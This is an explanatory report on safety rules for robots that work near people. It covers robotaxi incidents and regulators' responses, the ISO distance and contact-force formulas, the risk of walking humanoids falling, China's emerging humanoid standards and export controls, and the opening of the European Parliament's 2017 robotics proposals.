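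One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent its remote staff the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that, according to federal investigators, five other vehicles also passed that bus. A better driving program would not have prevented this violation, because the remote agent, whose role was to catch mistakes, gave the wrong answer.

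On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate. The vehicles remain in service while the inquiry continues. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number is hidden, so outsiders can't tell how common the violations were.

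A factory robot can keep its contact with people below set force limits, but a car has to brake in time. In Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported that the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. That comparison assumes the driver was also going 17 mph, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining that point.

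The car then behaved very differently from the one in the Cruise crash. It stopped and stayed where it was. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. In the Cruise case, a bystander made the emergency call.

### What the suspension achieved

The suspension and Cruise's own shutdown ended the danger from the software fault, but the cars had already kept driving for three weeks after the crash. It is hard to say how much harm this prevented. The pedestrian was the first a Cruise car had injured in more than five million miles, so a repeat within weeks was unlikely. If the dragging had been the only problem, a short stop until the update was ready would have been enough.

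There were other reasons to doubt Cruise, including the collision with the fire engine. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though it had only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the suspension delayed a safer service, especially as Waymo kept offering rides there.

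The clearest effect was to punish concealment. Koopman argues that poor disclosure, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down. A regulator can't judge a fault it hasn't heard about, and the DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Losing the permits also threatened Cruise's whole business, while the $2 million in penalties did not. Other companies had good reason to notice, although nobody can show that Waymo behaved better in Santa Monica as a result.

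Stopping every robotaxi in 2023 would have been a much worse decision, at least if Waymo's figures are right. They imply that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and most of those crashes were avoided since then. This assumes that each Waymo mile replaced a mile with a human driver, which overstates the benefit because robotaxis also drive empty between rides. Even half that many extra crashes would have been a lot of harm to accept because of a fault in another company's software.

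California suspended Cruise because of its crash and its conduct, not at random, so comparing Cruise with Waymo doesn't isolate the effect of suspension. A company that hides bad news may also have weaker engineering, in which case Cruise would have done worse than Waymo with or without its permits. The companies also had different software and owners, and Waymo gained when its main rival disappeared. Cruise was unlucky to be next to the Nissan, and nobody knows what a Waymo car would have done in the same lane.

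## Safety standards for robots that work beside people

Factories normally address a robot's safety before anyone works near it, whereas California suspended the driverless-car company Cruise after one of its cars injured someone. Factories use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), mainly ISO 10218. ISO published the first part, for robot manufacturers, in 2006 and the second, for companies that install robots, in 2011. It published new editions of both in 2025.

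For a long time, the usual safeguard was a fence around the robot. In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robot arms that share a space with people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the specification. The formula for the distance between robot and person is now binding. The limits on force and pressure are still guidance, but installers must measure the force and pressure of any contact they allow.

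An installer can choose among four methods of protecting people. A robot can hold still whenever someone enters its area, or it can move only while a person guides it by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person comes near. In power and force limiting, it may touch people, but only below force and pressure limits for each part of the body. The last two methods matter most here because they let a robot keep working by itself with people around.

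ISO also no longer treats any robot as safe on its own. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that under the 2025 edition only an application, meaning the robot together with its task and surroundings, can count as collaborative. This is sensible, since a robot arm that is otherwise safe becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

### Keeping a distance

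Speed and separation monitoring requires that the robot can always stop before a person reaches it, even if the two are moving towards each other. The shortest distance allowed between them is

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, and Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for a hand that gets past the sensor before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in locating the person and the robot.

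Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving at 1 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.10 m before it brakes and, if it slows evenly, 0.15 m while braking. The required separation is 0.89 m before the allowances for reach (C) and position errors (Z). *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), an experiment with a small industrial arm, allowed 8 cm for reach and 4 cm for position errors, which would bring the total to 1.01 m.

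More than 70% of the 0.89 m comes from the person's movement, so the result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a related standard, ISO 13855, sets this speed at 1.6 m/s, and at 2 m/s for a reaching hand. The experiment with the small arm assumed only 0.8 m/s because the working space was small. The same assumption would shorten the distance in the example above by 0.32 m. That may be reasonable in a cramped space, but it leaves less margin for someone who stumbles.

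Cautious safety calculations also reduce the time a robot spends working. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the usual calculation assumes a person keeps walking at a constant speed, so the robot often stops unnecessarily. Their software also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the two will come, and adjusts the robot's speed to match. They report that the better of their two versions kept the arm 63% closer to its planned path than the other. That figure compares two new methods, so it doesn't show how much time a factory would save over the usual method.

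### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting starts from how hard a robot may press on a given part of the body. ISO/TS 15066 models flesh as a spring. If F is the largest permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part, the most energy that the flesh may absorb is

E = F²/2k

The next step is to find how fast a robot can move without delivering more than that. When a robot hits someone, it slows down and the person's body starts to move, until both have the same speed. At that moment the flesh is at its most compressed. The energy stored in it is then ½μv², where v is the speed at which the two approached each other. The symbol μ stands for the reduced mass, which combines the robot's effective mass mᵣ and the mass of the body part mₕ as μ = 1/(1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

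v = F/√(μk)

A table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest as a force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit applies to sustained contact, for example when a robot pins someone against a wall. According to Zanella and colleagues, contact lasting less than half a second may reach at least twice the sustained limit, or 280 N for the chest, and the 2025 edition kept these limits unchanged.

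A 280 N limit allows the chest to absorb 280²/(2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass is 8 kg, and the speed limit is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s. At that speed the robot has about 2 joules of kinetic energy, of which about 1.6 go into the chest and 0.4 remain as movement of the robot and the person. The speed limit is about 40% of the walking speed in the earlier example, which is why contact-limited robots look slow.

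A robot's effective mass is usually half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). An empty arm with 20 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 10 kg. Picking up a 5 kg part raises that to 15 kg and lowers the arm's speed limit for contact with a person's chest to 0.54 m/s.

The speed limit also depends on where and how the robot makes contact. The back of the hand has the same force limit as the chest but three times the stiffness, so it may absorb only a third as much energy. The soft-skins study calculated a limit of 0.26 m/s for one common arm striking a hand-like measuring device. Contact with a small or sharp point can reach the pressure limit before the force limit. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated a limit of 0.50 m/s for an arm with an effective mass of about 12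 kg hitting 1 square centimetre of chest. The force limit alone would have allowed 0.58 m/s. The specification permits no impact on the head.

Engineers can combine the two methods. In the system that *Safe physical HRI* describes, the arm works at full speed until a person comes within 0.73 m, then slows to 0.42 m/s. At that speed, a blow to the chest stays within the limits, but the arm still has to stop before contact to protect the head.

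These limits are more precise than the evidence for them justifies. Most come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits leave some margin for people like the volunteers, but children and frail old people may have less. In 2016 ISO said it expected the values to evolve, but in 2025 it adopted them unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurements to raise engineering costs even for simple installations, and to discourage some firms from having robots and people share a space unnecessarily.

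### Why a walking robot can't simply switch off

Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could trivially satisfy the standards by staying switched off. That is true of an arm bolted to the floor, but not of a walking humanoid, which is dynamically stable, meaning it falls over without power.

An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor could release about 700 joules in a fall (80 × 9.8 × 0.9), about 440 times the 1.6-joule limit for brief contact with the chest. The floor and the robot's own frame would absorb much of that energy, and a glancing blow would deliver very little to a bystander. Even so, 1% of it would be more than four times the limit. The limit marks the onset of pain, so exceeding it fourfold need not cause serious injury, but someone underneath the robot could receive far more than 1%.

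Ding and colleagues at the engineering company Siemens call this problem the "fail-passive gap". To study it, they built a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace where a G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree, picked up and put down a small cube. A conveyor closed off most of the area, and a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone passing through) guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless message to stop and stand still.

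A conventional installation has a similar sensor and controller, but its last link is a pair of heavy switches that cut the power and have a known failure rate. In a Siemens example for an ordinary emergency stop, the whole chain has a calculated rate of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 15,500 years of continuous use. In the humanoid's workspace, the switches are replaced by Unitree's balancing software, running on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has established how often that software fails, so no failure rate can be calculated for the whole chain, and the engineers did not claim that it met the standards.

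Stopping also takes longer. A robot with both feet on the ground can stop quickly, but one in mid-step first has to put its foot down somewhere suitable. Braking too hard can knock it over. The G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the message. The table uses its slowest stopping time in the distance formula, assuming the robot walks at 1 m/s and slows evenly.

| | Robot arm | Walking humanoid |
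|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.10 s | 0.12 s |
| Stopping time | 0.30 s | 1.00 s |
| Distance the person covers at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 1.79 m |
| Distance the robot covers before braking | 0.10 m | 0.12 m |
| Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m | 0.50 m |
| Total before allowances | 0.89 m | 2.41 m |

Even a distance of 2.41 m may be too short. Ding and colleagues calculate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds from the longest wireless delay they measured, 39 milliseconds. But their system tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. That delay would increase the response time to about 1.27 seconds and the distance to 2.8 m. The formula also assumes that the robot stays upright. If it falls towards the person, it can reach further by about its own height.

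The engineers tested connection failures by interrupting the connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that falls in one trial out of five could also succeed 12 times in a row.

### What makers are doing about falls

The simplest safeguard is to keep people away from the robot. According to t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*, Agility's humanoid Digit has moved boxes of up to 16 kg for the clothing company Spanx in an area separated from staff by walls or laser barriers. A barrier protects people even if the robot's balancing software fails, provided they are too far away for the robot to fall on them. But separation defeats much of the purpose of a humanoid, which is to use the same aisles and workstations as people. For collaborative robots in general,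 Zanella and colleagues cite studies in which people and robots working together cut the time for a task by up to half compared with people alone.

Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, wants to give the robot time to reach a safe position before it loses power. It could slow down as someone approaches, put down its load, and get on its hands and knees. This would work well for a planned stop, but wouldn't help if the battery failed in mid-step.

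Neura Robotics, a German company, has designed its 80 kg humanoid to handle the failure of a joint such as a knee. If a knee stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal. Falling straight down would endanger fewer people than toppling over. But Reger was describing the intended behavior, and a buyer would want to know how often the robot falls this way when several joints fail at once.

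Other makers use wheels instead of legs. The Californian company Dexmate puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. A robot stands without power as long as its centre of mass stays above the area between its points of contact with the floor. A broad, heavy base makes this easy, so an emergency stop can again cut the power. Wheels can't climb stairs, but factory and warehouse floors are mostly flat. Of these designs, this one best addresses the problem of falling.

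Chipmakers are also selling separate safety processors. Mint describes a system from Nvidia that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe. Amit Goel, who runs part of Nvidia's robotics business, said the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. Frequent exchange should mean fewer needless stops, but it makes certification harder because engineers have to show that a fault in the main computer can't disable the safety processor, and every extra connection gives them more to check. Even if the processor detects every danger, it still has to stop the robot without making it fall.

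### Accidents so far, and Brooks's warning

The best-known humanoid mishaps of 2026 involved the robot that kicked a child in China and another that danced out of control in a restaurant. Both happened among members of the public, and the danger came from limbs moving under power rather than from falls. Humanoids can also fall, as a Digit did at a trade fair in March 2025. After carrying boxes for some time, it suddenly collapsed onto the concrete floor with its load.

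These cases reached the public as videos and news stories. Waymo's crashes can be compared with the miles its cars have driven, but nobody has comparable figures for the hours humanoids have worked near people. The makers' statement that they know of no serious injury is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially since so many of the robots work behind barriers.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, advises people to stay at least 3 metres from any full-size walking robot, partly because of how these robots balance. People store energy in their tendons and reuse it at each step, whereas most humanoids are stiff and correct a stumble by putting a lot of energy into their motors. If the correction fails, the legs are already moving fast and may hit someone. When a reader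 asked why the robot couldn't cut its motors as soon as it began to fall, Brooks replied that the limbs would still have that energy.

He also warns against judging large robots by small ones. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass goes up eightfold, and Brooks concludes that it needs at least eight times the energy. That figure is too low for a fall, which would release 16 times as much energy because the centre of mass would also be twice as high. Real designs don't scale up so uniformly, but people who have stood comfortably beside a child-sized humanoid have learned little about the risk of standing beside an adult-sized one.

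Brooks's 3 metres is a reasonable distance, although he doesn't calculate it and admits that a Digit once fell much too close to him. The slowest stop in the table, with the longest wireless delay, took 2.8 metres. Brooks overstates his case only in treating all full-size walking robots alike, since one that moves slowly and can kneel is less dangerous than one that runs.

### The standard expected in 2028

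In June 2024 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up a study group on standards for humanoid robots, led by Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International. Prather said that standards organizations used to wait until a robot had reached the market, but that humanoids were developing too fast for that, according to ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots Standards Needs* (2024).

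In September 2025, the group published *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). The group counted more than 160 models from over 120 companies, with an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. It identified stability as the critical bottleneck, because most existing standards assume a robot that stays upright without active control. It also recommended classifying robots by what they can do instead of whether they look human. One of its sample scales distinguishes robots that stay standing when switched off, robots that need active control to balance, and robots that also take steps. This is useful for safety because a humanoid on a broad wheeled base balances more like a cart than like Atlas.

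ISO is writing a safety standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, to fill a gap in existing standards. According to the proposal, as described in MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving about, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in industry. Balancing robots were already in use when the standard was proposed. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. By June 2026 a draft was before the ISO committee. It still needs a wider vote and final approval, and publication is due by mid-2028. China is also developing its own mechanical-safety standards.

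Federico Vicentini, who heads product safety at Boston Dynamics, leads the ISO working group. He told MIT Technology Review, whose article t3n published in German, that the group wants to standardize the goal and leave the method to designers. This makes sense while makers are still trying different methods, including kneeling, collapsing and wheels. But each maker must then prove that its method works, and somebody else must be able to check the proof. Agility's engineers, who also take part in the group, know the machines well and have an interest in a standard that their robots can meet.

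ISO limits the draft to workplaces that the public can't freely enter, so it would not apply to homes, or to restaurants and stages, where the 2026 mishaps took place. Rules for installing these robots in a particular workplace will come in a second part, which ISO plans to develop separately. For robot arms, the second part of ISO 10218 contains both the distance formula and the force limits. A factory manager in 2028 could therefore still lack a standard for letting people work next to a humanoid, even with a standard for the robot itself in place.

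### Whether to wait

Makers generally don't think they need to wait. A commenter on Brooks's article, who appears to speak for Agility, argued that factories already accept separate work areas for all kinds of robots, so humanoids need no special treatment there. The commenter also called 24 months a conservative estimate for developing a Digit that could safely leave its enclosure. Counting from the article's publication, that would be late 2027, before the ISO standard is due. Brooks replied that any timeline can seem conservative and turn out not to be.

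Safety engineers are more cautious about robots that work outside a guarded enclosure. Ding and colleagues consider a guarded workspace practical today if it has an external safety system made of certified parts, but conclude that nobody can yet certify the whole safety chain for a walking robot. Prather and Keller write that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people. Brooks doesn't expect walking robots to be certified for areas they share with people until someone invents a safer way for them to walk.

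Both sides therefore agree that work on robots behind barriers should continue, and they are right, since pausing it would prevent few injuries. They disagree about removing the barriers, and the case for waiting to do that is strong. Waiting has only modest drawbacks, because the robots can keep working behind barriers in the meantime, and Prather and Keller find that the return on buying one is still unclear.

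A fleet of 1,000 humanoids would have to run day and night for about 47 years without a dangerous failure to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that their stop function is as reliable as the calculated rate for ordinary machines in the Siemens example. For switches, engineers avoid such long trials by testing the parts and calculating the rest. They will need a comparable way to analyse balancing software, or they will have to accept a less demanding target and compensate by making robots lighter and slower and keeping them farther from people.

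The publication date of ISO 25785-1 is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to remove the barriers. It would be better to remove them once an independent assessment finds that a particular robot, at a stated speed and load, falls rarely enough when stopping to be safe around people. Wheeled robots that stay upright without power could meet that condition well before 2028, while some walking robots might not meet it even after the standard is published.

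## China's rules for humanoid robots

China is making humanoid robots in large numbers and writing its own rules for them without waiting for the international standard on balancing robots, due in 2028. Chinese factories built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and in October an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) expected more than 100,000 for the whole year, according to Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper. To reach that total, the factories would have to build about 50% more in the second half than in the first. The total would be more than three times the yearly capacity that Hyundai wants for Atlas.

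These figures count robots made, not robots in use, and they come from MIIT, the ministry that both promotes the industry and oversees most of the rules. In June, MIIT and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a drive to put humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of the year, and to build the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000, according to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency.

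### Frameworks and voluntary standards

On 28 February 2026 MIIT's technical committee on humanoids released a national "standard system" that sorts standards into six groups: shared basics, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users worked on it, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). The system is mainly a plan for the standards China wants, most of which had not yet been written.

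In August MIIT published a draft guide that set targets of at least 100 key standards and more than 200 companies applying them by 2028. The standards' subjects include grading what robots can do, testing them, giving each one an identifier and assessing their effects on society. The number of standards is a poor measure of safety, since a standard on connectors counts as much as one on falls.

China approved its first six national standards for humanoids in October, about 18 months after approving the start of drafting. They are voluntary and take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth describes a simulated test so that buyers can compare robots from different makers. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that a robot using one arm should pick up rigid objects in at least 90% of attempts and soft or fragile ones in at least 85%. E Lei, who handles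 standards at the Beijing innovation centre that led the drafting on movement, described such figures as minimums. They are low for home use, since a robot that only just met the standard for rigid objects would fail to pick up a cup in one of every ten attempts.

The most important figure for safety is the recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. Beijing Daily calls it a red line, but it is only a recommendation in a voluntary standard. A slower robot hits less hard, though it can still fall on someone. If the robot took just as long to stop, halving its speed from 1 m/s would shorten the separation calculated earlier for a walking humanoid only from 2.41 m to 2.10 m, because the person would still be walking.

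### A code for every robot

On 6 November MIIT proposed that every robot leaving a factory, including industrial arms and service robots, should carry a unique code. The code would identify the maker, the product and the individual machine. MIIT took comments until 5 December. The coding format is a voluntary standard, but IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, explains that a voluntary standard becomes binding in practice once a regulation cites it. MIIT could later use the same method to enforce other voluntary standards, such as the one on robots' speed near people.

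Humanoids already had a scheme of this kind. In May, MIIT's committee launched a platform that gives each robot a 29-character code, along with a standard for managing the robot throughout its life. Xie Shaofeng, the committee's chairman, explained in Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) that after an accident it is hard to tell misuse from a defect without reliable data. The code identifies the robot and its maker, but investigators also need a record of what the robot did.

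By early June the platform had issued codes to just over 28,000 robots. Factories made more than 40,000 in the first half of the year, on top of those built in 2025, so many robots probably had no code.

### Guidelines for researchers

On 30 November the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots. People must be able to pause, adjust or stop a robot, and a robot must not hide that it is a machine. Developers must look for signs of excessive dependence when they design for children, old people or people with disabilities. They must also give users a way to end a relationship with a companion robot, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*. They should reassess the risks after a major upgrade. Gong Ke, a member of the body that wrote the guidelines, argued that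 robots need such rules because engineers can often reverse a software error, while a robot may make a physical mistake that nobody can undo.

The guidelines don't bind products, but an auditor could fairly easily check one of their rules, which bars developers from optimizing for longer use or stronger attachment. The auditor can ask what a company trained its model to maximize and look at the training records. But the rule would still let a company train for customer satisfaction or subscription renewals, and a robot that people had grown attached to would do well on both.

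### Nine mandatory standards still to write

On 2 December MIIT proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids. They include standards on electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, logging and ethical design, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. None is in force. From 3 to 9 December MIIT asked the public whether drafting should begin, and each standard would then take 18 months to draft, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026).

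| Measure | Date in 2026 | Stage in early December | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards system | 28 February | Published | No |
| Guide to at least 100 standards | August | Draft | No |
| First six national standards | October | Approved, effective April 2027 | No |
| Identity codes for all robots | 6 November | Draft | Yes, if adopted |
| Ethics guidelines for research | 30 November | Published | Not as a product standard |
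| Export licences | 30 November | Final, effective 29 December | Yes |
| Nine mandatory standards | 2 December | Proposals to start drafting | Yes, once finished and in force |

The schedule is plausible because the six voluntary standards took about as long. If drafting starts around the new year, the mandatory texts should be ready in mid-2028. At 100,000 robots a year, Chinese factories would make another 150,000 by then.

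The ethics standard is the most unusual of the nine. While switched on, a humanoid would have to signal continuously that it is a robot. Its maker would have to limit excessive emotional companionship and could not design the robot to encourage emotional dependence. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. The standard would also require encrypted storage of biometric data such as faces and voices, time limits on keeping data, irreversible erasure when the robot is scrapped, and a tamper-proof identifier. The disclosure rule has a practical purpose because HokMind, a Chinese company founded in 2026, makes robots whose faces are almost indistinguishable from human ones at a distance, according to 72news' *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026).

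China had already begun to treat emotional dependence on chatbots as a harm, although data on such dependence are scarce. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator drafted rules that would have required companies to assess users' emotional state and dependence and step in when necessary. The draft covered products that imitate human personality, which is broad enough to include a talking robot. Earlier in 2026, the government also banned minors from having virtual partners, according to Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*.

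### A care robot from sale to scrapping

Suppose a maker gives a humanoid robot its code and registers it before selling it. An inspector can confirm both steps in minutes. Confirming that the code is tamper-proof is harder, because even if every attempt to change it has failed, a different one might succeed.

At set-up, the company needs informed consent to collect data. The father may not understand the question. His daughter does, but the cameras will mostly record him, along with nurses and visitors who never consented. The robot must also protect privacy automatically in private settings, and a tester could measure how reliably it recognizes a bathroom. But if it switches off its cameras there, it could miss a fall on a wet floor.

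A lit badge disclosing that the robot is a machine would probably satisfy an inspector, but the father might forget what it means. Spoken reminders would be clearer, but they would come to irritate the family enough that they'd want them turned off. To find out whether a signal works, a maker would have to run trials with people who have dementia and ask them what they think they are talking to.

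The drafters have to define emotional mode before anyone can test the one-touch control. When the robot asks the father how he slept, the question could be small talk or a health check. The same AI model may well produce both the small talk and the reminders to take his pills, so the maker can't simply disconnect a part.

Limits on companionship are harder still. Three hours of conversation a day might be too much for a man who has stopped seeing his friends because of the robot, but harmless for one who had no company before. Researchers would need to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who had no robot, which a short test before sale can't do. A better rule would forbid particular behaviour, such as pleading with a user who wants to end a conversation or discouraging him from phoning his daughter. Testers could check for that in scripted conversations.

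Nancy Dai of City University of Hong Kong, who studies how people interact with AI, singled out the rule on intimate contact as noteworthy because everyday AI has mostly had no body to touch people with. A tester can easily check whether a robot asks first, but the drafters will have to decide whether washing and dressing count as intimate. If they do, asking before every touch would make a morning wash tedious, while a single agreement in advance would mean little if the person later changed their mind. The robot also can't wait for permission when it has to catch someone who is falling.

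Two years later the robot needs a new main component. Under the committee's standard from May, the repair firm must have authorization, relink the code and retest the robot. This is sensible because a robot with a different arm or sensor may no longer behave as it did in its original tests.

When a family scraps a humanoid robot, someone has to permanently erase its data. A laboratory can check this by trying to recover files from the robot's memory. This test won't reveal copies on the company's servers, and erasing the robot's data doesn't undo any training that used the recordings. Deletion could also conflict with the planned standard on logging. If a father broke his hip while the robot was holding him, his daughter would want that day's records, but the time limit on keeping data might have passed before she asked for them.

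### Manufacturers among the drafters

The main drafters of the ethics standard include the manufacturers Unitree, UBTECH and AgiBot, along with Peking University and a national standards institute. According to SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026), an official chairs MIIT's committee, but four of its five deputy chairs come from companies that develop humanoids. One of the four is Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing.

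Manufacturers must be involved because they know what their machines can do and would have to build to the standard. But some of them profit from the attachment that the standard would limit. In June, UBTECH's UWORLD brand launched a humanoid with styled hair, so the company has a direct interest in how prominently a robot must show that it is a machine. The drafters listed in N1 include no organization of patients, carers or old people, and seven days gave such groups little time to comment. Adding them to the drafting group would be the easiest way to improve the plan.

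Starting early helps because makers can change a design more cheaply before it is in thousands of homes. But the mechanical-safety standard is on the same 18-month schedule as the ethics standard, even though physical injury is the better understood danger. The drafters will also have to decide what happens to robots already sold. A software update could add a spoken disclosure or a way to turn off emotional mode, but encrypted storage or a tamper-proof identifier might require new parts.

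China could have chosen a narrower restriction, letting factories keep buying humanoids but delaying sales for the care of children and frail adults until the mandatory standards were ready. Some families would have waited longer for help, which matters in a country with a shrinking workforce. But home use is not yet common, so the delay would have done little harm, and the people least able to protect themselves would not have been the first to try the machines.

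### Military use and export licences

The planned ethics standard is meant for civilian settings such as homes, hospitals and childcare. Chinese military institutions are testing humanoids for battlefield roles, according to N1, and organizers of the Zhuhai air show in December announced the first public appearance of a humanoid robot soldier. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military expert, said that humanoids could carry supplies in battle but could also be converted into lethal weapons, according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026). A rule that a care robot must ask before touching someone does not address that danger.

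The government does restrict what foreign armies can buy. From 29 December, exporters need a licence for a walking robot that meets any one of several criteria, including a weight of at least 80 kg with batteries, a top speed of at least 20 km/h, a range of at least 15 km, the ability to climb a 30 cm obstacle, radio or satellite communication, and the ability to work in extreme heat or cold. The Ministry of Commerce gave reconnaissance and bomb disposal as examples of military use, and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

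Most humanoids are exempt from the hardware rule, whatever their weight or speed. The rule excludes two-legged robots unless they can be combined into a machine that it does cover, so it applies mainly to robot dogs. The controls on software and know-how are broader and cover every type of legged robot. They include operating systems, training systems and the technology for dexterous hands, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore ship a humanoid abroad without a licence but need one to share the design of its hands. The announcement doesn't specify whether the operating system inside an exempt humanoid needs a separate licence.

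These licences control who gets the technology, not how many robots China makes or how safely the robots behave around people. They may also serve an economic purpose. China had recently banned exports of tunnel-boring machines and had earlier restricted rare-earth metals, which suggests a wider policy of controlling technologies in which it leads. Stan (2026) reported in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* that Unitree's shares fell, a sign that investors expected some cost to manufacturers.

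### The warning of a bubble

A year earlier, another part of the government had worried that the industry was growing too fast. On 28 November 2025, Li Chao, spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned of the risk of a bubble. More than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them similar, according to CNews' *Китай выпустил проект правил взаимодействия с антропоморфным ИИ*. She wanted to keep similar robots from flooding the market and crowding out real research, and proposed better arrangements for companies to enter and leave the business.

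The warning had no obvious effect on output. Chinese makers released more than 330 models in 2025, and by July 2026 the country had more than 400. Growth might have been faster without the warning, but the government was also promoting deployment.

Li's concern was economic, but a wave of bankruptcies would also affect safety. A care robot depends on its maker for software updates, spare parts and often servers. If the maker closes, the family may be left with a robot that nobody will repair, and creditors could sell recordings of the father along with the company's other assets. An identity code would still show who built the robot, but that company would no longer exist to take responsibility for it.

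## European law on machines that change their own behaviour

Nine years before China proposed its mandatory standards for humanoids, European lawmakers were asking who should pay when a robot does harm that nobody programmed. In its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution of 16 February, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to draft legislation on robots.

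Members were most concerned about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. Under the rules of the time, an injured person could usually claim from someone who should have foreseen the harm, or from the maker of a defective product. If a robot learned dangerous behaviour at work, the injured person might have neither claim, because nobody foresaw the behaviour and the robot had no defect when the maker sold it.

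### What the Parliament wanted in 2017

Members wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, possibly under a new agency, and a "black box" in each robot to record its actions and the logic behind its decisions. They also proposed a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, along with advice to designers to build in kill switches, make robots recognizable as robots, and get an ethics committee's approval before testing them with people.

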